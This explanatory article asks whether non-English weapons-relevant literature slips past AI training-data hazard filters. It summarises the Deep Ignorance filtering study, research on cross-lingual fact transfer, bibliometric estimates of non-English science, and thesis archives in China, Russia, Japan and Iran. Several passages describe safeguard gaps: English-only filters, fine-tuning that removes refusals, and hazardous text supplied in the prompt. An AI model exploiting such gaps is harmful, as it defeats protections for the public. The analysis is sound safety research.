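# Weapons-relevant scientific and technical literature published outside English

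## What counts as weapons-relevant literature outside English

Weapons-relevant literature outside English consists of papers, theses, patents, archival records and security write-ups in Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Persian and other languages that could help someone make or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a damaging cyberattack. Its writers need not have had weapons in mind. It can come from a state weapons programme, a public-health laboratory, an engineering faculty, or a security researcher who reports a software flaw to get it fixed.

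Translators, historians and intelligence analysts worked with this literature long before language models existed. It now matters to AI developers too, because large language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it not in English, and the most fully documented procedure for keeping dangerous material out of those collections relies on English.

### Training corpora and hazard filters

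A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a corpus that can hold hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns a fact because the fact makes some of the text easier to predict, and repetition helps a great deal. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inserting 2,048 made-up facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, into training text at controlled rates. Accuracy was at chance for facts a model had not been trained on and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

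Training corpora for language models are usually built from a web crawl, a large automatic copy of public web pages; Common Crawl is the best known. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a typical way to turn a crawl into a corpus: extract the readable text from each page, apply simple rules against spam, delete duplicates, and use a model to select the better pages. Some developers also filter by language. *Dolma* (2024) reports that, for the open corpus Dolma, keeping only pages that scored high enough for English removed 61.7% of the crawl data by size. A corpus filtered this way contains little Russian or Persian text of any kind, including weapons-relevant text.

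A hazard filter is one more step in the sequence. It removes dangerous documents before training starts, in the hope that the model never learns what they contain. Most people are more familiar with chatbot refusals, which developers train into a model that has already learned the material. If developers then release the model's parameters for anyone to download, making it "open-weight", a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it (training it a bit further on chosen text).

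*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this idea on biology. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for their data. They first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell the targeted knowledge from general biology and everyday prose. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus, or roughly 35 million of 410 million documents. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

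The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of exam questions on biology that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. When the models scored each possible answer separately, and so could not compare the options, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, about the 25% expected from guessing. In ordinary multiple choice the drop was smaller, from 43.0% to 35.4%, even though the researchers had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge scores, which averaged 55.5% against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. When the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the targeted text, scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

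That is a strong result for a simple method, but it has a major limitation. When the researchers put the relevant text into the prompt, the filtered models used it. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the work, reports scores close to the unfiltered model's in that setting. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture".

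The experiment was also almost entirely in English, including the main corpus, the term list and all of the classifier's training text. Most Chinese or Russian documents would probably contain fewer than two of the listed terms, so they would enter the corpus without the classifier scoring them. The filter could also remove harmless documents, because a classifier can give meaningless scores to text unlike its training data. There was a hint of this in the last phase of training, when the filter removed a harmless French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation tasks caused some of the errors, but they did not measure how the filter performs on any language other than English.

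Developers can build term lists and classifiers for more languages, but they need people who can label technical text in each language. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that filtering for toxic language (not weapons) for the multilingual model Apertus covered only nine languages and left text in languages with little digital material unfiltered.

Developers also use "filtering" to mean quite different things. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot cut the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It did this by removing cybersecurity material from the training data. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026),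 a Ukrainian news item that draws on Reuters. By contrast, the safety filter in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers personal data and explicit content but not hazardous material, and leaves the detection of individual harms for later.

Developers also cannot count on fixing the problem after training. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to make a trained model forget something using English. The forgetting typically carries over to other languages only partially and inconsistently.

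### Weapons-relevant, dual-use and published

*Weapons-relevant* means able to help someone make or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or a damaging cyberattack, whatever the author intended. *Dual-use* means useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Most weapons-relevant work is dual-use, but dual-use is a broader category that includes a great deal of microbiology, chemistry and programming.

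Deciding which dual-use work to include is a matter of judgement. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that journals check for it unevenly. A workable reading of "able to help" is that the work must help with a specific step that a weapon requires and that ordinary laboratory or software work does not. Without this limit, every chemistry textbook would qualify. Filter designers face the same difficulty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls classifier-based filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, because filtering acts on the model's underlying knowledge, while what matters is what the end user can get out of the model. It still rates filtering as the safer option while later safeguards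 remain weak.

US export-control law offers a usable test for *published* in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology counts as published once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences that anyone interested can attend and open websites all qualify. The rule does not bind a Russian university or a Japanese publisher, but its two conditions (the public can get the text, and may pass it on) also work well for literature from other countries.

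A *secret* text fails that test because a government or an owner forbids its circulation. If someone leaks it, it can still end up on the open web, so a crawl may include unpublished texts. *Sensitive* means that somebody thinks a text should be handled with care, and people apply the word to both public and restricted documents.

The *merely alarming* text, which deals with a frightening subject but gives no usable help, causes the most confusion in practice. A random sample of the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed included a news item about oil prices during a wave of Covid and an encyclopedia page on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The amount removed also depends heavily on the settings. The term list alone caught 8.42% of the main corpus; with the classifier added at its most permissive setting, the figure fell to 0.94%. Over-removal did little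 damage to these models, and EleutherAI concluded that under-filtering is the more common concern. But neither percentage is an estimate of how much weapons-relevant text the corpus held, and running a filter on text in another language would not be enough to count such text there.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a veterinary institute publishes a routine paper in Russian on how well an existing vaccine protects cattle. The paper is dual-use in the loose sense that all work on disease is, but it is not weapons-relevant, because whatever a reader might learn from it about laboratory practice applies to almost any laboratory. A hazard filter might well still remove an English version. The sample of removed documents in *Deep Ignorance* includes a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients.

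A Japanese historian's book about who ran a wartime weapons programme, whom it harmed and what happened to the staff afterwards is not weapons-relevant. The book is published and its contents are alarming, but they don't help anyone build a weapon. If an appendix reproduced documents produced inside the programme, the appendix would need its own assessment, and the whole book would count as weapons-relevant if the appendix did.

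A Chinese university may restrict an engineering thesis but post its abstract on an open website. Only the abstract is then published. A reader can learn from it that the work exists and roughly what resulted, but seldom how to repeat it. A document is *captured* when a training corpus contains it as readable text, not merely as a link, title or abstract, so a crawler that copies the abstract page has not captured the thesis. If the university later lifts the restriction and puts a bound copy in a public reading room, the thesis becomes published under the American test, but crawlers still cannot reach it.

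The hardest of the four is a patent whose text is public but vague. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* counts patents and published applications from any patent office as public unless a secrecy order covers them, but a public patent may not be useful. An applicant who wants broad protection may describe a range of variants without indicating which of them works well. A specialist could perhaps fill the gaps from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, but a novice could not. Such a patent falls outside the definition if the vagueness covers the step that matters, and an expert has to read the patent to find out because the title and classification code don't provide enough information.

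### The argument in four premises

The worry about this literature and language models comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Weapons-relevant material exists in languages other than English.
2. Part of it has no *English equivalent*, that is, no English text from which a reader could learn the same thing, whether or not that text is a translation.
3. Training corpora capture part of the material that has no English equivalent.
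4. The captured material adds something: it lets a person do more, with the model's help, than English sources would allow.

If all four premises hold, an English-only hazard filter leaves an important gap. Each premise applies only to what remains after the previous one, so the amount shrinks at every step, and the argument fails if nothing remains at any step.

Given how much science and engineering is published in other languages, it is hard to believe that all the potentially weapons-relevant material outside English is secret, routine or merely alarming. At least some of it probably counts as weapons-relevant literature. But a single genuine example would be enough to make that true, so it implies almost nothing about how much there is.

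The claim that no English equivalent exists is easier to get wrong. It would be false if the authors had always published the same results in English as well, or if other people had reached them independently and published them in English. A missing translation is not enough to establish it. The claim covers the whole of the English literature, and people who make it have usually searched only a part.

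Capture fails if the documents exist only on paper, behind a login or as scans without readable text, or if filters for language, duplicates or quality remove them. A language filter like Dolma's makes capture nearly impossible. The premise can therefore be true of some models but not others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mention filtering for harmful content don't give precise details of what they removed.

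The last premise can fail on the side of the text or on the side of the model. The text may be wrong or obsolete, or useless without tacit knowledge. Or the model may have read it without learning anything that it can produce for someone who asks in English. On this second possibility there is good experimental evidence. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two languages at once and fitted the accuracy on each made-up fact *f*, for questions in language A, to the equation

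acc_A(*f*) = α + β_A·N_A(*f*) + β_B·N_B(*f*) + ε

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model met the fact in each language and ε is the error term. The ratio 100 × β_B/β_A then gives the value of one exposure in the foreign language as a percentage of one exposure in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it came to 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models of 360 million parameters, and to 5.9% in a model of 7 billion. Even two copies of English, given separate sets of tokens, shared nothing measurable.

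Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after removing every sentence from that text that mentioned the subjects of their test facts. A large majority of the facts that the model had learned in English did not carry over into Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in English text, hardly transferred.

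These findings count against the worry, because a document without an English equivalent is likely to be rare, and models learn rare material worst and transfer it least. In the main runs by Gaber and colleagues, the smallest nonzero dose was 20 documents per fact, so the runs give no direct figure for a fact that appears only once.

The evidence against the last premise is not conclusive, though. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the 7-billion-parameter result suggests that transfer improves with size. Oji and colleagues also tested transfer from English into Persian, while the worry is about the reverse. And weak transfer between languages doesn't matter when the question and the document are in the same language.

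A model with a search tool can also read a document that was not in its training corpus, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* read text in their prompts. *Deep Ignorance* played this down in 2025 on the grounds that a person with the same search tool could read the text directly. O'Brien now considers that a misjudgement, made with the chatbots of that summer in mind. The reasoning was weak even then for a text in a language the person could not read.

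## How much journal science appears in other languages

Estimates of the share of scientific papers in languages other than English range from under 4% to more than a third, mostly because they use different databases. Web of Science, a commercial index, considers citations when selecting what to cover, which favours international journals in English. OpenAlex, a free index run by a non-profit, accepts almost any scholarly document whose basic details it can collect. Google Scholar has even looser criteria and includes a lot of material that was not published in journals.

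Most of the figures here come from three studies. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) used the largest dataset, about 88 million articles and conference papers. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAlex with Web of Science and checked OpenAlex's language labels by hand. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) searched Google Scholar only for documents on biodiversity conservation.

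| Study | What it counted | Years | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Céspedes and colleagues | Web of Science | 2000–2020 | 96.4% |
| Pradier and colleagues | Dimensions, with language labels from OpenAlex | 2023 | 85.51% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | OpenAlex, labels as given | 2000–2020 | 75% |
| Céspedes and colleagues | OpenAlex, labels corrected | 2000–2020 | 68% |
| Amano and colleagues | Conservation documents in Google Scholar | 2014 | 64.4% |

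### The largest count

Pradier and colleagues took every article and conference paper from 1990 to 2023 in Dimensions, another large index, and looked up the language of each one in OpenAlex by matching DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers register for papers. The share in English fell from 93.86% in 1990 to 85.51% in 2023. Output in English grew from 877,493 papers a year to 4,989,675, but the percentages imply that output in all other languages grew much faster, from about 57,000 to about 846,000. Some of the growth in other languages is real, and some comes from databases getting better at indexing journals that already existed.

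Only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster than English over the period, so the decline of English is little evidence of a shift toward Chinese, Russian, Japanese or Persian. Indonesian rose from a tiny share to 2.69% of papers in 2023, helped by a 2014 government decree that required universities to make their scientific publications openly available. French dropped to 1.05%.

Pradier and colleagues describe their figures for other languages as lower bounds, partly because OpenAlex labels many non-English papers as English. Papers without a DOI also often drop out, and in one survey they cite, 54% of the Latin American journals in a large open-access directory have no permanent identifier. Both indexes also rely on Crossref, one of several agencies that register DOIs. Most of the others are in Asia, so Asian journals are more likely to be missing. The researchers therefore decline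 to draw firm conclusions about Chinese-, Russian- and Korean-speaking countries, which leaves the biggest study weakest on two of the languages that matter most here. They considered the number for Russian so unreliable that they moved it into the "Other" category, although Russian was common enough to have its own line.

It also gives a rough breakdown by field. Nearly all papers in the natural sciences and engineering are in English, and the share is slightly lower in biomedicine. The social sciences and humanities have the lowest share, at 91.33%. These figures look too high next to the 85.51% for 2023. They probably pool all the years since 1990, and they may leave out papers that Dimensions could not assign to a field. The ranking of the fields is more believable than the exact percentages.

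### How language labels go wrong

OpenAlex infers a paper's language by running a detection program on the abstract, or on the title if there is no abstract, rather than on the paper itself. Most papers in other languages also have an English title and abstract. OpenAlex may pick up only the English version, in which case it records a Chinese-language paper as English.

To find out how often OpenAlex lists the wrong language for an article, Céspedes and colleagues had 14 people look up 6,836 records and note the language of the full text. They could determine it for 5,747. The sample contained similar numbers of records for each of the main languages, so the researchers weighted each record by how many articles it represented. They found that 14.7% of articles were in a different language from the one listed. Correcting for these errors lowered the English share from 75% to 68%.

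Most of OpenAlex's language errors are papers in other languages labelled as English. Slightly more than 3% of the articles labelled English were in Chinese. That is about 5.5 million papers, enough to nearly double the Chinese count. About 4 million more were in Russian, enough to almost triple the Russian count. OpenAlex's Russian labels are correct 95.5% of the time, but a count based on them would miss most Russian papers.

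The correction has its own weaknesses. The coders could not find the full text of 986 records, and if texts in other languages are harder to find online, the corrected English share is still too high. About 19% of the documents they verified were not research articles, regardless of how OpenAlex classified them.

*Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) investigated why China's output of English-language papers, in OpenAlex's data, caught up with that of the United States in 2011 and then collapsed until 2016. Web of Science and its main commercial rival, Scopus, show steady growth for both countries over the same years. To check whether OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China by mistake, the researchers first looked up the 50 most productive of the institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, and all 50 were Chinese.

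A change in OpenAlex's sources explains the bump. From 2003 to 2011, OpenAlex took around 60% to 70% of its Chinese papers from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database. By 2016 it took almost none. With the CNKI papers removed, the bump disappears. Zheng and colleagues then sampled CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled English and found that 99% were in Chinese. China only appeared to match American output in English in 2011 because OpenAlex had counted Chinese-language papers as English.

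Céspedes and colleagues estimate that 3.6 million Korean papers are labelled as English, but Zheng and colleagues found few mislabelled papers in their Korean sample. The difference may arise because Zheng and colleagues could sample only papers that listed an institution in South Korea, and OpenAlex often lacks that information. Neither result is strong evidence about a single country.

### Why conservation research gives a higher figure

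Amano and colleagues translated two conservation keywords into 16 languages and searched Google Scholar for documents from 2014. They found 75,513 documents, of which 35.6% were not in English.

Part of the gap between this result and the others comes from the method. A Google Scholar search in Spanish can find a document that has no DOI and no English title. Of the documents that the researchers examined, 46 of the 94 in Spanish and 28 of the 80 in Japanese had neither a title nor an abstract in English. An index built around English metadata would often miss these. Google Scholar also includes grey literature (theses, reports and conference papers issued outside journals and commercial publishers). That does not explain the whole gap, since 26 of the 46 Spanish documents were journal articles, books or theses. The two keywords may also match relevant documents better in some languages than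 in others.

English speakers may not find a paper published in another language even if it has an English title. Amano had published six peer-reviewed papers in Japanese, all with English titles. Searching Google Scholar for the English titles found only two of them, while searching for the Japanese titles found all six.

If a training corpus included a Chinese paper with its English abstract, the abstract might contain enough terms from the *Deep Ignorance* list for a hazard filter to send the paper to its classifier.

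The rest of the gap comes from the subject. Conservation is local. A park manager in Spain needs to know about Spanish species and may not read English comfortably. In a survey by Amano and colleagues, 13 of the 24 directors of Spanish protected areas who responded said that language was a barrier to using scientific papers. Chemists have less reason to write for a local readership, because a reaction works the same way in any country. This fits the near-total dominance of English that Pradier and colleagues found in the natural sciences. Applied work for a domestic industry may be closer to conservation, but that is a guess.

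The mix of languages is also quite different from the one at issue here. Spanish and Portuguese made up almost two thirds of the non-English documents. Simplified Chinese accounted for about 6% of all documents and Japanese for 0.6%. Applying the 35.6% figure to chemistry or microbiology in Chinese or Russian would be a mistake.

### National journal systems

China has by far the best-documented journal system of the four countries considered here. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Blue Book on China's Scientific Journal Development (2022)* counts 5,071 journals in science, technology and medicine at the end of 2021. Of these, 4,482 (88%) were in Chinese, 420 were in English and 169 used both languages.

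Formal control of these journals is spread across many organisations. Each journal has a managing organisation (roughly, a supervisor), a hosting organisation (roughly, a sponsor) and a publishing organisation. In 2021 there were 1,325 managing, 3,153 hosting and 4,354 publishing organisations. About 96% of the publishing organisations published a single journal, and only ten published more than ten each. Most were the editorial office of one journal. A central platform such as CNKI is therefore very useful, because it brings together journals that readers would otherwise have to find one at a time.

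The number of scientific journals in China is growing slowly, and much of the growth is in English-language titles. The total rose from 4,973 in 2018 to 5,163 in 2022, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and English-language titles rose from 333 to 434. The total reached 5,211 in 2023, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *China publishes blue book on scientific journal development* (2024). That year, Chinese authors published 728,700 papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. Of those papers, 33,400, or less than 5%, appeared in journals published in China.

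The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of China's Scholarly Publishing System* (2026) describes policy discussions in China about placing 20% to 50% of nationally funded research in Chinese-owned journals. Such a rule would move many papers to those journals, but not necessarily into Chinese, because China's newer journals are mainly in English.

Many Chinese-language papers carry an English title and abstract, which is why OpenAlex has mislabelled so many of them as English. The full texts are harder to access. Zheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAlex stopped receiving CNKI papers because CNKI tightened access for users abroad, but they had no inside information from either organisation.

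The language studies contain no comparable census of journals for Russia, Japan or Iran, only partial evidence about their languages. The 4 million mislabelled papers suggest that English abstracts are common in Russian-language papers too. Web of Science has a separate Russian citation index, which is another reason a count based on its main collection would be too low.

The evidence on how much science is published in Japanese seems contradictory. Pradier and colleagues found that Japanese-language journals had a small and shrinking share of Dimensions, with a sharp drop in the last two years of their data. Articles in those journals cited almost only English-language work. Yet Japanese papers make up 31 times as large a share of OpenAlex as of Web of Science. The Emerging Technology Observatory, an American project that tracks research, has combined more than 280 million articles in its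 Merged Academic Corpus. According to the corpus's *Documentation*, Japanese is the most common language for titles after English, at 5%. The sharp drop in Dimensions is more likely to reflect a change in which journals were indexed than a real decline in Japanese publishing, because databases built on Crossref cover Asia patchily.

Persian is the least studied of the languages covered here. It is not one of the 11 languages that make up over 95% of the articles in OpenAlex, so Céspedes and colleagues examined at most 50 articles labeled as Persian, far too few to estimate how many Persian papers are mislabeled as English. A low count of Persian papers would not mean that Iran produces little science, because Iranian researchers can publish in English.

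### What changes when analysts include CNKI

CNKI holds newspapers, yearbooks, theses and patents as well as journals. Its journal collection has more than 60 million full-text articles from over 10,000 journals in all subjects, according to East View's *China Academic Journals*. East View also claims that CNKI covers 99.9% of mainland academic journals, but this is a marketing figure from a company that sells access to the collection. CNKI still covers far more Chinese-language science than any other source.

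In *Bigger Than You Thought*, Xie and Freeman (2018) calculated how many articles the Chinese database CNKI adds to those in Scopus. CNKI listed 4,216 journals in science, engineering and mathematics in 2017, while Scopus covered only 329 science journals in Chinese. In 2016 Scopus contained about 1.63 million articles worldwide, and CNKI contained about 1.56 million more in journals that Scopus did not cover. These journals, almost all in Chinese, published nearly half of the combined total. In a later version of the paper, Xie and Freeman calculate that China would account for 62% of the world's scientific articles if these were included.

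They don't accept that figure, because CNKI and Scopus articles are not equivalent. CNKI articles are shorter and have about 9 references each, compared with 42 in Scopus. About three years after publication, 44.6% of CNKI articles from 2013 had no citations, compared with 29.0% of those in Scopus. Students often have to publish part of their thesis to graduate, which produces many narrow papers. Universities also pay and promote researchers for publishing in international journals, so the best work tends to appear there.

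Xie and Freeman therefore set an exchange rate between the two databases. An average Scopus article from 2013 received 11.31 citations over the following three years, counting citations from both databases, and an average CNKI article received 2.28. The ratio is 0.20, so they count a CNKI article as one fifth of a Scopus article. China's share of world science is then

(0.233 × S + 0.20 × C) / (S + 0.20 × C)

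where S is the number of Scopus articles, C is the number of articles found only in CNKI, and 0.233 is China's share of Scopus. That share already includes some credit for researchers with Chinese names who work abroad. With the 2016 numbers, the result is 36%. The same weighting reduces the CNKI journals' own share of world science from 49% to 16%.

Weighting papers by citations is a reasonable if crude way to judge which country leads in science. It is much less useful for judging what a language model or a determined reader could learn, since a paper that nobody cites may still contain a correct procedure. Citations also partly reflect who can read the language, since Chinese researchers read the English literature but very few people outside China read the Chinese literature. About half of the journal references in CNKI articles went to international journals, but only 0.29% of those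 in non-Chinese Scopus articles went to journals found only in CNKI. The second figure rests on just 58 references in the researchers' sample, but the imbalance is too large for sampling error to explain.

Xie and Freeman also note that some researchers publish similar articles in both Chinese and English, for instance to reach doctors in China. These pairs make the Chinese literature look more separate than it is. Xie and Freeman's figures leave out science that is neither in Scopus nor in Chinese, so they somewhat overstate China's share.

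The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, added the Chinese database CNKI to its collection of research papers and warned that its counts of AI research might therefore differ from others'. In later advice on measuring national research, CSET compared its results for 2018 to 2022 with those of an Australian think tank that used Web of Science. CSET found that American researchers had produced more of the highly cited work on machine learning, while the think tank found that Chinese researchers had. This difference can't be attributed to CNKI alone, because the two groups also used different methods to identify relevant papers and divide credit between countries, and different definitions of "highly cited".

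CSET's collection no longer draws on CNKI. According to ETO, which is part of CSET, many organisations outside China have lost access to the Chinese sources ETO once used. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a tool that tracks research trends, attributes this to Chinese policies and says that the Almanac now covers only "English-language" articles, defined as those with an English title or abstract. Papers written in Chinese therefore count as English if they have either one, and are otherwise left out. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses CSET data with the same restriction, so its chart shows only part of China's output.

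### From all science to weapons-relevant science

Suppose someone did establish that 16% of the world's scientific articles are in Chinese. It would be tempting to conclude that about 16% of the weapons-relevant ones are too. That follows only if weapons-relevant articles are equally common in every language. In general,

share of weapons-relevant articles in a language = *s* × (*b*_L / *b*)

where *s* is the language's share of all articles, *b*_L is the base rate in that language (the fraction of its articles that are weapons-relevant) and *b* is the base rate across all languages. If the Chinese base rate were half the overall one, the answer would be 8%. If it were double, the answer would be 32%. The studies above estimate *s*, with difficulty, and none of them measures *b*_L.

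Base rates probably differ between languages, partly because the mix of subjects differs. A language used mainly for education research and local medicine would have a low base rate. The type of paper also matters. Adding 1.56 million CNKI articles to a count raises *s* a great deal, but if most of them are narrow student papers on routine topics, *b*_L falls and the number of weapons-relevant articles may hardly change. The base rate is lower still when the most original work goes to English-language journals. But papers written for domestic engineers may contain more practical detail than papers written for international journals, which would raise it. It is not clear which effect is larger.

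Secrecy also makes published research a less reliable guide to how much work was done. CSET notes that publication is less common in areas dominated by armed forces or companies, and ETO acknowledges that it cannot know how much research stays hidden. Countries differ in what they keep secret, so a language could have a small public literature on a subject because little work was done or because the state blocked publication.

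These counts also leave out older research, though age does not make it less true. Pradier and colleagues start in 1990, Céspedes and colleagues start in 2000, and the CNKI series starts in 1980 but covers only China. The counts therefore exclude nearly all of the research that Soviet scientists published in Russian.

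## Theses and patents

Counts of journal articles leave out theses and patents, two large bodies of technical writing that go back well into the Soviet period. The Russian State Library in Moscow holds theses defended since 1944. The Soviet patent office received more applications than any other patent office from 1964 to 1969, according to *Patents highlights*, a statistical summary from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization.

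Theses matter mainly because they are long. Journal authors fit their methods into a few paragraphs and assume that readers know the rest. A thesis has room for the whole procedure, often with the raw data and failed attempts, and examiners expect enough detail to see that the student did the work. In Russia, a thesis must contain all the arguments needed to support its results, as *Digital library of dissertations and authors’ abstracts* explains. Theses therefore record some practical knowledge that would otherwise stay tacit, and the next student in the laboratory may use them as manuals.

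Few theses written in Chinese, Russian, Japanese or Persian have a full English version. The student may publish the main results in a journal, sometimes in English, but the article may not include the full procedure.

Theses are also less reliable than their length suggests, since beginners write them and only a few people have to read them. In *Iranian National Electronic Theses and Dissertations Program*, Alidousti and Rasuli call ghostwriting a serious issue in Iran. If a student bought a thesis, it may describe a procedure that nobody ever carried out.

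### Four national collections

The four countries differ less in how many theses they hold than in who can read them.

| Country | Size of the collection | Who can read the full texts |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 500,000 doctoral theses since 1984, plus master's theses | Subscribers, in China and abroad |
| Russia | 1.2 million theses; over 1 million digitised theses and authors' abstracts | Visitors to the library, and users of partner libraries that pay for access |
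| Japan | About 180,000 digitised doctoral theses | About 10,000 open to anyone online, 140,000 open to partner libraries and registered residents of Japan, 20,000 only inside the national library |
| Iran | Over 738,000 master's and doctoral theses | Users of the national database, five a week, after an embargo; no full texts from health-ministry universities |

The Chinese figure comes from East View's *China Doctoral Dissertations*, a sales page for part of CNKI whose numbers are not all consistent. The page lists 532 institutions as covered, but it also gives the 241 institutions with exclusive or sole licences as 74% of the national total, which would make that total about 326. The two figures probably date from different years. Half a million is still believable as an order of magnitude. There are probably several times as many master's theses, because Chinese universities award roughly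 ten master's degrees for every doctorate.

Russian totals often combine theses with authors' abstracts, the short booklets in which candidates summarise their work before the defence. RGUB's *Electronic Dissertation Library*, a page from Russia's state library for young people, puts the national digital archive at 1,240,657 theses and abstracts in 2018, growing by more than 30,000 theses a year. If every thesis came with its abstract, only about 620,000 of these items were theses. The 1.2 million in the table covers only theses and comes from the Russian State Library's annual statistics, *2024 год в цифрах* (2025).

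Evdokimov and Ruth write in *On the Establishment of the Information System* that readers could use the digitised theses for free in the library's halls but had to pay for remote access. Since October 2019 the Russian State Library has offered other libraries a "virtual reading room" under a paid contract, and 132 such rooms were operating at the start of 2025. Some theses are restricted, and readers can open them only through the reading-room software. That software failed for a time after the company that certified the library's website stopped serving Russian organisations, and the library had to issue a new version. Recent theses are easier to get because, since 2014, Russian rules have required the institution that hosts a defence to post the full text on its website beforehand.

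Japan also treats old and new theses differently. Its national library, the National Diet Library, aims to collect every doctoral thesis (National Diet Library, *The Current Status and Problems Concerning the Acquisition of Doctoral Dissertations*, 2025). Most of the theses it has digitised are probably older ones that arrived on paper. In a July 2025 progress report, the library counts 1,482 partner libraries in Japan but only 11 abroad, so a foreign reader has little chance of seeing most of these digitised theses. Since 2013, authors have in principle had to publish doctoral theses online, according to a guide by the library. A university may accept a summary instead if the author has a compelling reason, such as a pending patent.

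Iran built its thesis collection by requiring students at most universities to upload their thesis to a national institute, IranDoc, in order to graduate. Alidousti and Rasuli work at IranDoc. Between January 2009 and June 2023, 577 institutions contributed. The collection is still growing fast. *Iran's National Portal for Registration of Theses, Dissertations, Proposals Releases Report*, a news item from the Iranian outlet ANA, reports more than 48,000 new theses in a single half-year. Coverage has gaps because seminaries do not cooperate and Islamic Azad University, which has a great many graduate students, participates only partially.

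IranDoc puts the first 20 pages and the bibliography of a thesis online immediately, and the full text of a doctoral thesis 30 months after the defence. For master's theses, Alidousti and Rasuli give the delay as 18 months in one place and 24 in another. IranDoc limits users to five downloads a week because it lacks bandwidth, not for security reasons, but the limit is a strong barrier to copying. One user would need more than 2,800 years to download 738,000 theses. For universities under the health ministry, which train Iran's doctors and do much of its research on infectious disease, the database offers only abstracts and catalogue details.

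Secrecy rules keep some theses out of these collections. Iranian law requires registration only of unclassified theses, and Russia has a separate procedure for candidates whose work uses state secrets. Such rules should exclude most deliberate weapons work. They are much less likely to exclude dual-use work that a civilian department regards as routine, because a thesis is classified only if someone recognises the risk.

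### A thesis that went unnoticed abroad for seven years

A public thesis can go unread for a long time. In April 2012 six men who had been clearing bat droppings from a copper mine in Yunnan, in south-western China, went to hospital with severe pneumonia, and three of them died. A 2013 master's thesis in Chinese, available online through CNKI, described their symptoms, scans and treatment in detail. The magazine *Science* reported the deaths in 2014, but English-language coverage gave few clinical details.

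Rahalkar and Bahulikar (2020) report in *Lethal Pneumonia Cases in Mojiang Miners (2012) and the Mineshaft* that a Twitter user emailed them a link to the thesis in May 2020 after reading their preprint, which mentioned the illness. They read the thesis with Google Translate. A professional English translation was online by the time their article appeared that October. They use the thesis to argue for a view about the origin of COVID-19, but the dispute over that view doesn't affect these dates.

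Lack of interest probably explains more of the seven-year delay than language does. Almost nobody outside China had a reason to look for the thesis before 2020, and once people had one, a volunteer found it within months. The thesis was also a clinical report, not weapons-relevant literature, and people know about it only because somebody found it. Readers therefore cannot infer from it how many other theses remain unread abroad, or whether any would be useful to a weapons effort. It does show that a document can be public, and its subject known in English, while the details stay in one language.

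### CNKI closes and reopens

Three years later, the same volunteer could not have downloaded the thesis from CNKI outside China. From 1 April 2023, CNKI suspended full-text downloads abroad for theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. The stated reason was that China's internet regulator had imposed new oversight requirements on these types of content in March, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *Joint statement* (2023), which librarians' groups in Europe and Britain also signed. The suspension applied regardless of subject, to economics theses as well as chemistry theses.

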